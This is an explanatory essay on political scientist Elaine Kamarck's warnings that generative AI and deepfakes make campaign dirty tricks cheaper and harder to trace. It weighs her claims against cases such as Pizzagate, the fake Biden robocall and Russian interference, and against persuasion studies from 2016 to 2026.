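# Elaine Kamarck on deepfakes, generative AI and the integrity of US elections

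## Kamarck's party background and history of campaign dirty tricks

Elaine Kamarck is an American political scientist at the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, and a long-standing member of the Democratic National Committee (DNC), which runs the national Democratic Party. Since 2018 she has argued that artificial intelligence makes the old campaign practice of dirty tricks cheaper, faster and harder to trace. She worries that a few voters will believe the lies, though she does not expect most to, and that a few thousand votes can swing a state in a close presidential election.

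Kamarck worked on campaigns before she wrote about deepfakes. The National Academy of Public Administration's profile, *Elaine Kamarck*, lists early posts on the DNC's senior staff and in the 1980 Carter-Mondale campaign. She wrote her doctoral dissertation on how the parties nominate presidents, and told the Niskanen Center that she already knew the Democratic side because she had worked on nominations for the DNC. According to the Brookings profile, also titled *Elaine Kamarck*, she received her doctorate in 1986, served in the Clinton White House from 1993 to 1997, and became a member of the DNC and its rules committee in 1997. She started at Harvard's Kennedy School that same year, took leave in 2000 to advise Al Gore's presidential campaign, and later wrote *Primary Politics*, a book on the nominating system. Brookings still lists her as a lecturer at Harvard.

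The DNC sets the rules for Democratic primaries, the elections in which voters choose the party's candidates. It had 448 voting members in 2025, more than half of them from state and territorial parties, according to WHYY's *Democrats will choose new party leadership today*. Its rules committee has power over candidates. In June 2026, the committee voted for stiffer penalties on states that hold unsanctioned early contests and on candidates who take part in them, the DNC (2026) announced. Kamarck used her own seat in 2018 to co-sponsor a resolution asking campaigns to disclose attacks on elections.

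In the general election, nearly every state gives all its Electoral College votes to the candidate who comes first there, so the contest comes down to the few states that either side could win. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes. Darrell West, a Brookings colleague of Kamarck's who has written two books with her, said in 2024 that he would worry less about disinformation without the Electoral College, because millions of votes usually separate the candidates nationally.

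Kamarck's later work refers repeatedly to generative AI and deepfakes. Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, audio or video from a written request. A deepfake is audio, video or imagery, made or altered with AI, that shows a person saying or doing something they did not.

Kamarck wrote the first two of her main works on the subject alone and the books with West:

- 2018: *Malevolent soft power, AI, and the threat to democracy*, a Brookings paper on Russian interference in the 2016 election and on what AI might add to it.
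- July 2019: *A short history of campaign dirty tricks before Twitter and Facebook*, an essay for a Brookings series on election interference.
- December 2019: *Dirty Tricks in the Digital Age*, with West. This is an e-book of about thirty pages, which combines material from Kamarck's essay with material from West's companion piece, *Digital threats to campaign 2020*.
- November 2023: *AI will affect the 2024 elections*, a Brookings podcast in which West interviews Kamarck.
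- September 2024: *Lies that Kill*, with West, a guide to disinformation for ordinary citizens that also covers public health, climate change, race and war.
- Autumn 2024: two public events, Brookings' *Strategies for People to Protect Themselves from Disinformation* (2024), with West, on September 18, and a webinar that the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR, 2024) held jointly with Brookings on October 2, where Kamarck spoke without him.

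The 2019 essay is the foundation for the rest, because there Kamarck says what a dirty trick is.

### Dirty tricks and negative campaigning

Kamarck distinguishes dirty tricks from negative campaigning. She writes that an attack ad may be offensive but rests on something true, whereas a dirty trick is a complete lie. She quotes the political journalist David Mark, who draws a similar line between charges that contain "at least a kernel of truth" and "dirty tricks or cheating". She regards negative campaigning as ordinary politics. She told The Independent that campaigns start out positive and go negative when they think the attack will not "boomerang backwards".

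Kamarck's example of ordinary negative campaigning is an ad from the 1988 presidential race between Vice President George H.W. Bush and Michael Dukakis, the governor of Massachusetts. It attacked Dukakis over Willie Horton, a Black man serving a sentence for murder in that state who had left prison on a weekend furlough, kidnapped a young couple, stabbed the man and raped the woman. The ad showed a frightening photograph of Horton alongside one of Dukakis with the caption "Allowed Murderers to have Weekend Passes". Kamarck calls the ad racially incendiary, but she still counts it as negative campaigning because the furlough program existed, the crime happened much as the ad described it, and Dukakis had defended the furloughs.

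Kamarck contrasts this with Pizzagate. In 2016, users of the message board 4chan went through emails that hackers had stolen from John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's campaign, and decided that "cheese pizza" was code for child pornography. Right-wing websites and Russian operatives spread the story that senior Democrats, including Clinton, ran a child sex ring out of Comet Ping Pong, a Washington pizzeria. The building had no basement to hide children in, but a North Carolina man named Edgar Welch believed the story. Kamarck told the CFR audience that Welch drove to the restaurant with a shotgun and a handgun, shot his way in to rescue the children, and found a frightened man unloading pizza dough.

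"Nothing about Pizzagate was real," Kamarck writes. That is correct about the accusation, but the emails and the restaurant were real. If a kernel of truth anywhere in the story were enough to make it negative campaigning, Pizzagate might qualify. Kamarck's test therefore works only if one applies it to the charge itself, that these people abused children, and ignores the real material around it. The Horton ad has the opposite problem. Its facts were accurate, but the caption attributed to Dukakis a program that had begun in 1972 under a Republican governor, after a court decision. Kamarck's distinction depends on whether someone made an attack up, not on how unfair or harmful the attack is.

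### What the tricks are for

Kamarck groups campaign dirty tricks by whether they aim to create doubt about a candidate's character, confuse voters about the election, break into the opponent's camp for information, or interfere with the vote count.

The character smear she describes in most detail is the one against Senator John McCain in 2000. McCain had just beaten George W. Bush in the New Hampshire Republican primary, and South Carolina was next. Callers posing as pollsters asked Republican voters there whether they would be more or less likely to support McCain if they knew he had fathered an illegitimate Black child. The question implied this false claim without directly stating it. McCain and his wife had adopted a daughter, Bridget, from Bangladesh, and she was campaigning with them in the state. In a memoir quoted by The Independent, McCain later wrote, "There wasn't a damn thing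 I could do about the subterranean assaults". He lost South Carolina and then the nomination. The Bush campaign denied involvement, and Kamarck blames only "opponents of McCain".

Kamarck saw another case firsthand in 2004, when a group called Swift Boat Veterans for Truth bought television ads disputing the medals that John Kerry, the Democratic nominee, had won in Vietnam. Fox News invited her on air as a Democrat who would probably defend him. She asked the Kerry campaign for its response and learned that it had none, because his consultants feared that hitting back would make him look angry and prolong the story. In September the Navy reviewed the medals and found them all properly awarded, but Kamarck thinks the ads had already hurt Kerry by then.

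These judgments are plausible and come from an insider, but Kamarck doesn't measure how many votes either smear moved, so they don't establish that the smears caused the losses. The effect is even less clear in the third of her big character cases. In 1972 a forged letter accused Senator Edmund Muskie of using an insulting word for French Canadians. He still won the New Hampshire primary, but by less than people expected, and that disappointment hurt him.

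A trick can confuse voters without involving a scandal. In June 2012, Wisconsin held a recall election, a special vote on whether to remove Governor Scott Walker in mid-term. Voters reported automated calls saying that anyone who had signed the recall petition did not have to vote. Signing had no such effect, so petitioners who believed the call would have missed the chance to vote against Walker. He kept his job with a comfortable 53 percent of the vote, so the calls illustrate how such a trick works but are poor evidence of one deciding an election. Intent can be hard to establish. In 2018, Congressman Lee Zeldin's campaign mailed flyers that listed an absentee ballot deadline one day too late. The campaign and its printer called it a mistake, but the campaign had made the same mistake in 2016.

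Kamarck's main example of breaking and entering is Watergate, the burglary of the DNC's headquarters on June 17, 1972. It led investigators to a program of dirty tricks to re-elect President Richard Nixon. Because the burglars bungled the job and the *Washington Post* publicized it at once, nobody ever learned what they were after or how they meant to use it.

Her modern parallel contains a factual error. Kamarck writes that the Internet Research Agency hacked the email systems of the DNC and the Clinton campaign in 2016 and passed what it found to WikiLeaks. The agency was a Russian operation that ran fake American accounts and bought advertisements on social media, as she had written in the 2018 paper. US prosecutors attribute the hacking to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, and a grand jury indicted twelve of its officers in July 2018, a year before the essay. According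 to the Department of Justice's *Grand Jury Indicts 12 Russian Intelligence Officers for Hacking Offenses*, officers in the GRU's Unit 26165 sent deceptive emails to campaign staff, stole their passwords and used them to get into the party's networks. They then planned with Unit 74455 to release the documents through a website called DCLeaks and an invented Romanian hacker called Guccifer 2.0. These are charges rather than convictions, and none is against the Internet Research Agency.

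Kamarck also treats two leaks as one. She writes that the stolen material became public in time for the Democratic convention in July. That is true of the DNC's emails, which led the party's chair, Debbie Wasserman Schultz, to resign. But WikiLeaks began publishing Podesta's only on October 7, according to the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. Her general point holds despite both errors, since somebody clearly did break in. The confusion matters more for remedies, because better password security might have stopped the GRU but would have done nothing about fake accounts on Facebook.

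The last aim is to corrupt the count, and the standard example is Lyndon Johnson. Johnson had lost an earlier Senate race in Texas amid reports of widespread fraud, and in 1948 he ran again, against former governor Coke Stevenson. A late return from one precinct in the town of Alice added 202 voters, some of them dead or out of the county on election day, and Johnson won by 87 votes. The ballot box later disappeared. This is the only one of Kamarck's cases in which a reader can compare the size of the trick with the margin and see that it was large enough to change the result.

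It is also one of only two cases in which she names Democrats as the likely cheats. The other is the 1946 congressional primary in Boston, where John F. Kennedy's father allegedly paid a custodian named Joseph Russo to run against his son and split the vote of a city councilor with the same name. In every case after 1970 that pits one party against the other, Democrats are the victims. A Republican insider would probably have chosen different cases. The list can't show which party cheats more, but the four aims don't depend on that.

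### Why the calendar matters

Kamarck considers these tricks worse than ordinary slander because elections have a fixed date. A company can disprove a false rumor and win its customers back the following year, but a candidate has only until Election Day. Public attention peaks just before then, and US elections, she writes, "cannot be re-run", so a late lie can sway the vote even if everyone later agrees it was false.

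That is slightly too strong, because in February 2019 North Carolina's election board ordered a new contest for a seat in Congress after an operative tampered with absentee ballots. But that was a remedy for corrupted ballots, and it does not help a candidate whose voters believed a false story. The Russian hacking fits Kamarck's argument well. Public accusations against Moscow began before the vote, but the charges against named officers came twenty months after it. Kerry's case suggests that lateness is not the only problem, since the Navy cleared him weeks before the election and, by Kamarck's account, it did not help much.

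Kamarck says campaigns often ignore an outrageous lie because they assume nobody will believe it, or because answering would spread it further. But in a tight race, she adds, the lie can matter even if only a very small fraction of the electorate believes it, and people who reject the details may still conclude that something must be wrong with the candidate.

### Cases that do not fit

Some of Kamarck's examples don't fit her own definition. Her character smears include the articles in which James Callender, a partisan journalist of the early 1800s, alleged that Thomas Jefferson had fathered children with Sally Hemings, a woman he enslaved. DNA testing in 1998 supported Callender, as Kamarck notes in the essay and had noted three years earlier in *Has a presidential election ever been as negative as this one?*, a Brookings piece on the election of 1800. By her definition, the story was negative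 campaigning rather than a dirty trick. Yet for nearly two centuries people called it a classic dirty trick, and in 1873 a writer in *The Atlantic* thought Jefferson's defenders had definitively disproved it. Anyone removing complete lies from the campaigns of that era would very likely have removed this true story.

Kamarck calls Florida's "butterfly" ballot of 2000 the best example of inadvertent confusion. Its layout led some people to mark both Al Gore and another candidate, which voided their votes. It was not a dirty trick, because nobody meant to deceive voters, but with only 537 votes between the candidates, it may have mattered more than most of the deliberate schemes on her list.

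Break-ins also fit poorly under "complete lies", since burglary is not a lie and the DNC's stolen emails hurt the party because they were authentic. Mark's looser phrase, "dirty tricks or cheating", covers the whole list better.

Kamarck's essay ends with an example from the internet age. In May 2019 someone slowed down real footage of Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, so that she seemed drunk. People had viewed it more than two million times by the time major news outlets were reporting that it was doctored. Facebook left it up, and its maker was still unknown when Kamarck wrote. She offers the video as proof that the old tricks have become "cheaper, faster and easier to hide", and it is good evidence of the speed and concealment. However, it was made without AI from a recording of words Pelosi had really said, and a deepfake doesn't need such a recording.

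## Why Kamarck thinks AI makes election deception more dangerous

Kamarck's 2018 Brookings paper on AI starts with Russia's interference in the 2016 election. Joseph Nye, her colleague at Harvard, had defined soft power as "getting others to want the outcomes that you want", through persuasion rather than force. Kamarck calls the Russian campaign a malevolent use of soft power because it used persuasion and deception to damage another country's democracy. Her main example is a group of Russian accounts posing as Black activists. One of them, "Woke Blacks", told its followers they would be better off not voting at all. Another, "Blacktivist", bought Instagram ads for Jill Stein, a third-party candidate. Kamarck suspects that Russia's efforts to make Black voters not want to vote helped lower Black turnout.

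The label stretches Nye's idea a little, because a country's soft power usually comes from its own appeal and these operatives hid which country they worked for. But it captures Kamarck's worry that a hostile state can damage an election without tampering with voting machines. She thinks Russia wanted to destroy faith in democracy as well as help Donald Trump.

Kamarck writes that all of that "pales in comparison" to what AI could do. She imagines automated callers that respond immediately to a voter's worries, faked videos of candidates, and software that secretly adjusts the vote count.

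### Persuasion in a single exchange

In 2016, Hillary Clinton's pollster, Joel Benenson, found that many people who should have been Clinton voters were considering a third party. The campaign then had to identify those people and send them a message such as "Don't waste your vote". Kamarck imagines an AI that does both in one phone call. It hears the voter's concern, answers it at once, and records how the voter reacts. She compares this to high-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell shares in fractions of a second. A candidate could use the AI to reassure voters, and a rival or a foreign power could use it to feed their doubts. If a voter is skeptical of "Hillary the killer", it can try a story about Benghazi instead.

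Bayar (2026) warns in *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters* that campaign chatbots may give people false information or make promises the campaign doesn't endorse.

Experiments support part of Kamarck's prediction. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 British adults chat with AI models that tried to change their minds on political issues. A conversation was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. The researchers also built something close to Kamarck's learning machine by training a second model on more than 56,000 conversations to predict how far each reply would shift a person's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least twelve replies and sent the one predicted to shift opinion most. This added about 2.3 percentage points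 to the effect of freely downloadable models, but only about 0.6 points for models that companies such as OpenAI had already refined.

Tailoring the message to the voter did much less, as telling the model about a person's views, and in some versions their age, gender and party, added less than half a point on average. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* reports that AI messages moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 points, but neither personal targeting nor conversation clearly improved on a single generic message. The two studies differ on the effect of conversation, but both suggest that personal targeting matters less than Kamarck supposed.

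The number of claims seems to matter more. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI against elite debaters and professional canvassers in text chats about British policy. AI shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters and 5.9 points more than the canvassers. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had practiced against it. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive.

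Kamarck was right that speed would be a big advantage, but the AI seems to persuade people more by making many claims than by finding the one answer that suits a particular voter. She also wrote in 2018 that voters "respond best to real people", though they didn't in these text chats.

The effects fell from 12.9 points just after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later, but they would have little time to fade if the conversation took place in the last week of a campaign. A better reason for caution is that the participants were paid volunteers whose chats typically lasted 14 minutes, while a voter can ignore a text from a campaign.

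Other research has looked beyond opinions on policy. Short chats with chatbots moved potential voters in three countries toward the candidate they liked less, including before the 2024 contest between Trump and Kamala Harris, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizable effects on behavior, including whether British adults signed real petitions with their names and email addresses. The persuasive machine Kamarck described exists, but none of this research measures votes cast, so the machine's effect on an actual election is still conjecture.

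### False words in a candidate's mouth

When Kamarck wrote in 2018, faking a speech on video meant reshaping the speaker's mouth to match an audio clip, which required a lot of footage of the speaker. She therefore thought world leaders such as Barack Obama were the most vulnerable. But she pointed out that even small campaigns often send someone to film the opponent, so a trickster might have plenty of footage of a minor candidate too.

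Kamarck's main concern is timing. She borrows the idea of first-mover advantage from the study of war and argues that whoever releases a convincing, damaging fake about 48 hours before Election Day will probably gain from it. She leaves open whether later fakes would work as well. To show that late news can move votes, she cites two true stories. George W. Bush had to admit to an old drunk-driving arrest just before the 2000 election, and FBI director James Comey reopened the investigation into Clinton's emails eleven days before the 2016 election. These cases make the danger plausible, but they can't show how many people would believe a fake.

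Generative AI can now produce the fake itself. Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026) describes an ad from the National Republican Senatorial Committee, the party's Senate campaign arm. In it, James Talarico, a Texas Democrat running for the Senate, appears to call radicalized white men the country's greatest domestic terrorist threat and add, "So true. So true." Talarico never filmed it. The ad mixes his real old posts with invented remarks, so by Kamarck's definitions it is partly negative campaigning and partly a dirty trick. It came out more than seven months before the election, and its source was clear. Kamarck's scenario is worse because the target has two days to respond and may not know who is responsible.

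Kamarck also hoped that AI would help expose dirty tricks, but the chatbots most people use aren't much help yet. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes tests that the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, ran between February and August 2026. Most of the chatbots could not identify AI-made images, audio or video, even when they had made the material themselves. Specialist detection software may do better, but a voter who sees a suspicious clip the weekend before an election is more likely to ask a chatbot.

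### Small changes to the count

Kamarck's third fear is that AI could break into a state's counting system and change the totals as they come in. Older kinds of fraud were often easy to spot because a precinct might report more votes than it had residents. Politicians also know roughly how many votes to expect from each place. Software that had learned those patterns could spread small changes across many precincts and keep each total believable. Kamarck thinks this would be "nearly impossible to detect".

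The idea that AI could alter a US vote count remains conjecture, with no known case of it happening. Kamarck's paper doesn't explain how the software would get into the system, which is the hard part. It also leaves out the obvious check of counting the paper ballots by hand, which could reveal the difference because changing a reported total doesn't change the ballots.

Kamarck sounded more confident at the Council on Foreign Relations' *Virtual Public Forum on Election 2024* (2024), where she said that representatives of both parties watch every count, which makes the system hard to manipulate. Their presence is reassuring about ballot stuffing, but they wouldn't necessarily notice altered software.

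Powers Gardner and Cleland (2026), in *Protect Elections by Punishing Deception Narrowly, Not by Banning Technology*, cite a report from Los Angeles County's registrar that people used AI to alter public footage of ballot counting in California's June primary to support claims of fraud. This complicates one of the remedies Kamarck favors. At the Brookings event in September 2024, she praised Arizona's secretary of state for showing the counting centers on video around the clock. Such footage lets honest people check the process, but it also gives forgers real footage of rooms and election workers to alter.

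### Cheaper, faster and easier to hide

Kamarck illustrates this broader claim with the slowed-down Pelosi video, which was a simple edit. But in her 2019 Brookings essay, she mentions it right after predicting that deepfakes will make attacks on a candidate's character more potent, so a reader could easily mistake it for a deepfake. Kamarck and West are clearer about this in their e-book, and they add that Facebook labeled the video as fake.

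The e-book's example of DeepNude, a $50 app that turned photographs of clothed women into realistic fake nudes, better shows what AI adds. An anonymous developer trained the app on 10,000 pictures and began selling it in June 2019. The developer withdrew it within days after an outcry, but others copied the software. At the 2024 event Kamarck said that fake nudes of women politicians appear "all the time". West added that people no longer need technical training to make convincing fakes, because they can type a request or fill in a template.

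A foreign government can reduce the labor it needs in the same way. Ahmed describes an Iranian operation that used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write almost 100 fake news stories for small and medium-sized outlets around the world. Some legitimate outlets published the stories, but OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT, caught the operation. Using a company's chatbot gives that company a chance to notice the deception, a risk the maker of the Pelosi video didn't face.

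### The "perfect storm" of 2024

A month before the 2024 election, Kamarck told the Council on Foreign Relations audience that several dangers had come together in "a perfect storm". She said the tools for making and spreading fakes were better than ever, and anybody could use them. The country was so polarized that people on each side would believe almost anything about the other. The race was also so close that fooling a couple of thousand voters could swing a state.

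West had used the same phrase two weeks earlier, and he made the argument about the Electoral College more fully. He thought the presidency might come down to 20,000 votes in a handful of states, whereas Joe Biden had won the national vote by almost 7 million in 2020. He worried about the 5 to 10 percent of voters who still hadn't made up their minds after living through the Trump and Biden presidencies.

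This argument has a gap because polarization and the close race involve different voters. The people most willing to believe a terrible story about Harris were mostly going to vote against her anyway, while West's undecided voters were less committed to either side. The argument works better if partisans spread the lie and it reaches undecided voters. West came close to saying this when he noted that people pass on stories they know are false because the stories embarrass the other side. A lie might also keep a candidate's lukewarm supporters from voting.

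Even then, a lie that a few thousand people believe changes the result only if its net effect on votes, after any backlash and any lies from the other side, is larger than the margin. In a very close race, a good ad or a badly designed ballot could also change the result. Kamarck and West show that disinformation could decide such an election, but their argument can't be used to estimate how likely that is.

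### The Springfield rumor

Kamarck's main illustration in that talk was the false story that Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating people's pets. She gave the audience a chronology:

- **June 2024:** Local Facebook groups posted pictures of children chasing geese and ducks in parks. Rumors followed that birds were going missing and that Haitian immigrants might be eating them.
- **August:** Blood Tribe, a neo-Nazi group, spread the rumors on Telegram and Gab, two social media platforms, and marched in Springfield on August 10. A resident told the city commission that migrants were eating ducks from the park.
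- **September 5:** A Trump supporter with about 2,000 followers posted the story on X.
- **September 6:** End Wokeness, an account with three million followers, picked it up. The account used a photograph of a man holding a bird, with no confirmation of who he was or where he was standing.
- **September 7:** Ian Miles Cheong, a commentator with a large following, posted a picture of police arresting a woman with a dead cat. She was not Haitian, and the arrest took place in Canton, another Ohio city.
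- **September 9:** J.D. Vance, the Republican candidate for vice president, repeated the claim on X.
- **September 10:** Trump repeated it in the presidential debate.

Springfield then had 33 bomb threats, by Kamarck's count. The city evacuated public buildings, and state police went into the schools.

Very little of this needed AI. The pictures in her account were real photographs with a false story attached, and the rumor grew because people with increasingly large audiences repeated it. Kamarck says algorithms and bots help spread shocking stories, but software that chooses which posts to show people is different from generative AI, and she doesn't say how much either contributed in Springfield. Pizzagate had spread in much the same way eight years earlier.

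The rumor may not have started as a deliberate lie. West said at the September event that reporters had found the woman behind it, who had made an almost random comment and was now embarrassed. In his account, organized networks then saw a chance to spread an anti-immigrant message. Better deepfake detection would not have stopped them. The case is good evidence that a false story can do real harm to a town, but we can't tell from it whether the story won or lost Trump any votes.

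### The money in disinformation

Kamarck and West stress that people spread lies for profit as well as for political gain. West said the profits surprised him most in their research for *Lies that Kill*. A website can earn money from subscriptions, advertising, and sales of hats and mugs that display its readers' beliefs. As an older example, he cited the Ku Klux Klan, whose financial records the economists Roland Fryer and Steven Levitt obtained. The Klan took in $25 million in 1924, or more than $300 million in today's money, and required members to buy their official robes from it.

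Kamarck's modern example is Alex Jones, the host of the conspiracy show Infowars. After a gunman murdered children and staff at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut in 2012, Jones told his audience that the massacre was fake and the victims were actors. The parents sued, and the case exposed his finances. Kamarck says he made "a lot of money" from subscribers, merchandise and speaking fees, but she doesn't give a total or say how much came from the Sandy Hook lie, an amount that would be hard to separate from the rest of his business.

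Jones built that business without generative AI. AI adds to the danger Kamarck warns about because it lowers the cost of making false stories, while each click or T-shirt sale can still bring in as much as before. Some producers of false stories don't care about politics. Kat Duffy, who spoke alongside Kamarck at the Council on Foreign Relations event, described overseas content farms that turn out whatever gets the most clicks, and said generative AI had made them much faster.

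## How far the 2016, 2024 and 2026 elections bear out the warning

Kamarck and her skeptics disagree about whether a deception can change enough votes to decide an election, and about whether the main danger comes from the technology or from the people who believe and repeat what it produces. Kamarck tried to quantify the first in her 2018 paper, using the 2016 election.

### The missing Democratic votes of 2016

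In that Brookings paper, Kamarck compares Barack Obama's 2012 vote with Hillary Clinton's 2016 vote in three counties with large Black populations, each in a state Clinton narrowly lost.

| County | Obama, 2012 | Clinton, 2016 | Fall | Trump's margin in the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wayne (Michigan) | 595,846 | 519,444 | 76,402 | 10,704 |
| Milwaukee (Wisconsin) | 332,438 | 288,822 | 43,616 | 22,748 |
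| Philadelphia (Pennsylvania) | 588,806 | 584,025 | 4,781 | 44,292 |

Clinton would have won Michigan if she had won back one in seven of Wayne County's missing votes. In Wisconsin, she needed slightly more than half of Milwaukee County's. But all of Philadelphia's missing votes would have covered only about a ninth of the gap in Pennsylvania.

Pennsylvania matters because winning Michigan and Wisconsin alone would not have made Clinton president. Trump won states worth 306 electoral votes and needed 270. Without Michigan's 16 and Wisconsin's 10, he would still have had 280. Clinton also needed Pennsylvania or another state of similar size, and Pennsylvania is where Kamarck's figures are weakest.

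The bigger difficulty is establishing what caused the fall in votes. Kamarck accepts that there were "undoubtedly many contributing factors", including Obama's absence from the ballot and Clinton's lack of charisma. She doesn't think these explain enough, because Black turnout rose in 2000 and 2004 even though the Democratic nominees, Al Gore and John Kerry, weren't charismatic either. She also thinks the racism of Trump's campaign should have brought more Black voters out. She therefore calls Russian voter suppression "a likely suspect".

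A simpler explanation may be that Obama had drawn unusually large numbers of Black voters to the polls. According to Census Bureau surveys, about 60 percent of eligible Black voters nationwide turned out in 2004, when Kerry ran, a record 66.6 percent in 2012 and 59.6 percent in 2016. Turnout had gone back to roughly its level before Obama ran.

There are other possible causes too. Wisconsin held its first presidential election under a law requiring photo identification, and Kamarck lists such laws among the obstacles Black voters face. She also criticizes the Clinton campaign for having too few people working in Wayne County. The county totals also include white voters, some of whom switched to Trump.

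Black turnout fell by 12.4 percent in Michigan and 12.3 percent in Wisconsin but only 2.1 percent in Pennsylvania, which is also odd if Russian posts caused most of the decline. The Russians may have targeted some places more than others, since Kamarck says they had stolen the Clinton campaign's internal modeling. But she offers no evidence that their messages reached more people in Detroit than in Philadelphia.

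### What happened to people who saw the Russian posts

A better test is to follow individual voters. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) combined surveys of 1,496 American Twitter users with a record of the posts in their feeds. In April 2016 and again just before the election, respondents said whether they preferred Clinton or Trump. The polling firm YouGov collected their actual votes afterwards. The researchers checked whether people with more Russian posts in their feeds had moved toward Trump.

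They found no meaningful relationship. Their best estimate was that exposure changed Trump's vote by −0.18 percentage points, with a range from −1.15 to +0.78. They also tested whether Clinton's supporters gave up on her and stayed home or chose a third party, as Kamarck suspected, and found no sign of it.

The distribution of the posts helps explain this result. One percent of users accounted for 70 percent of exposures, and strong Republicans saw about nine times as many Russian posts as Democrats or independents did. Most of the audience already liked Trump. In the last month of the campaign, the median user's feed contained no Russian posts. The average user's feed contained about four a day, compared with 106 posts from national news organizations and 35 from American politicians.

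The study does not entirely rule out Kamarck's theory. Eady and colleagues compare their estimate with Trump's margin of 0.77 points in Wisconsin, which they call his closest win. Michigan was closer, at about 0.2 points by Kamarck's figures, and the range of estimates includes changes larger than that. But only about a fifth of American adults used Twitter, so any effect on its users would be smaller across a whole state.

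The study also doesn't cover Instagram, where the fake "Blacktivist" account ran its ads, or the hacking of Democratic emails. Its national sample is too small to show much about Black voters in Detroit or Milwaukee. Even so, the study is more direct evidence than Kamarck's county totals, and it makes it unlikely that Russian tweets decided the election.

### The fake Biden call

The first big AI deception of the 2024 campaign closely resembled the scenario Kamarck had described six years earlier. On January 21, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call in what sounded like Joe Biden's voice. It began with "What a bunch of malarkey", a favorite Biden expression, and told Democrats to save their votes for November. Voting in a primary doesn't stop anyone from voting in November, so this was the kind of dirty trick that confuses voters about the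 election itself. The caller ID showed the number of Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state Democratic Party who was helping the write-in campaign for Biden.

Steve Kramer, a political consultant, organized the call. He had worked for Dean Phillips, a congressman running against Biden, though Phillips's campaign said it knew nothing about the call. Kramer paid Paul Carpenter, a New Orleans magician, $150 to make the recording. Carpenter said the job took him less than 20 minutes and cost him a dollar. Kramer said he spent about $500 in total and did it to warn the country about AI.

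The state attorney general's office estimated that the call went to between 5,000 and 25,000 people. Biden won with about 64 percent of the vote, even though supporters had to write in his name. He finished more than 50,000 votes ahead of Phillips, so the call could not have changed the winner even if every recipient had been a Biden supporter who stayed home. We don't know how many recipients stayed home.

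The case supports Kamarck's view that AI makes such tricks cheap and fast. It is weaker evidence that they are hard to trace, since Kramer admitted his role about five weeks later, after Carpenter told his story to NBC News. But the primary was over by then, which fits her point about timing.

Kramer was harder to punish than to find. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates phone calls, fined him $6 million over the falsified caller ID. It had already ruled on AI voices in robocalls by then. Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, agreed to pay $1 million. New Hampshire prosecutors also charged Kramer with voter suppression and impersonating a candidate.

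At trial, Kramer's lawyers argued that the primary had been a meaningless straw poll. The DNC had given South Carolina the first primary, and New Hampshire had gone ahead without the party's approval. Kamarck sits on the committee that drew up that calendar. The lawyers also argued that Biden wasn't a candidate in the primary and that the recording never gave his name. In June 2025, the jury acquitted Kramer on every count, partly because of the dispute over party rules, although he had openly admitted commissioning the fake message from the president.

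### The case that AI's effect was overestimated

The November 2024 result was less close than Kamarck had feared in her "perfect storm" talk a month earlier. Kamala Harris would have needed Wisconsin, Michigan and Pennsylvania to win, and Trump carried them by about 230,000 votes combined. To reverse the result, a deception would have had to switch some 115,000 of his voters to Harris, in the right proportions across the three states. Because 2024 was not a very close election, the result doesn't refute Kamarck's point about such elections.

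Simon and Altay (2025) go further in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, arguing that the large effects people predicted for generative AI in the 2024 elections never happened, and that there were good reasons to expect they wouldn't. Voters already have party loyalties, often from early in life, and their social groups and circumstances also shape how they vote. A campaign must first get their attention and then change their minds.

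Ordinary political advertising shows how hard it is to sway voters. Campaigns and their allies spent more than $15 billion in the 2024 US election cycle. Yet Simon and Altay cite Joshua Kalla and David Broockman's analysis of 40 field experiments, which estimated that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. In another experiment, researchers removed political ads from some people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election and found no effect on turnout or on how people felt about the candidates.

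But Kamarck's warning doesn't depend on a large average effect. In one experiment that Simon and Altay cite, an eight-month ad campaign against Trump in 2020 targeted a group drawn from 2 million persuadable voters. The ads raised turnout among people leaning toward Biden by about 0.4 percentage points and lowered it among people leaning toward Trump by about 0.3, though the second figure was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Effects of that size wouldn't matter in most elections, but they could in a state as close as Michigan was in 2016. However, the campaign cost nearly $9 million, and a single fake is unlikely to reach as many people as often.

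Most of this evidence also concerns ads. The chatbot experiments in Britain changed opinions more, at least among paid volunteers who stayed for a whole conversation. Simon and Altay's argument therefore explains 2024, when campaigns made little use of such conversations, better than it predicts later elections.

The Brennan Center agreed in 2025 that AI hadn't disrupted the 2024 election, but it expected the effects to grow and worried about the harm fakes do to voters' trust in election information. These positions are compatible because fakes can make people less willing to believe accurate reports about an election without disrupting it. Simon and Altay also take the risk to trust seriously, but they think alarm about AI may itself make people less satisfied with democracy.

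### The Talarico videos and the 2026 midterms

AI attack ads were much more common by 2026. The best-known target was James Talarico, the Texas Democrat. Senate Republicans ran an ad in which a deepfake of him read his old posts aloud and made remarks he never made. It lasted nearly a minute and a half, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate GOP uses James Talarico’s words against him with deepfake attack ad* (2026). CNN's Daniel Dale reported that the party's national campaign organization had used AI fakes before, but had never shown a fake candidate talking so realistically for so long. An expert told him the face and voice were very good, and that the sound and picture were only slightly out of sync.

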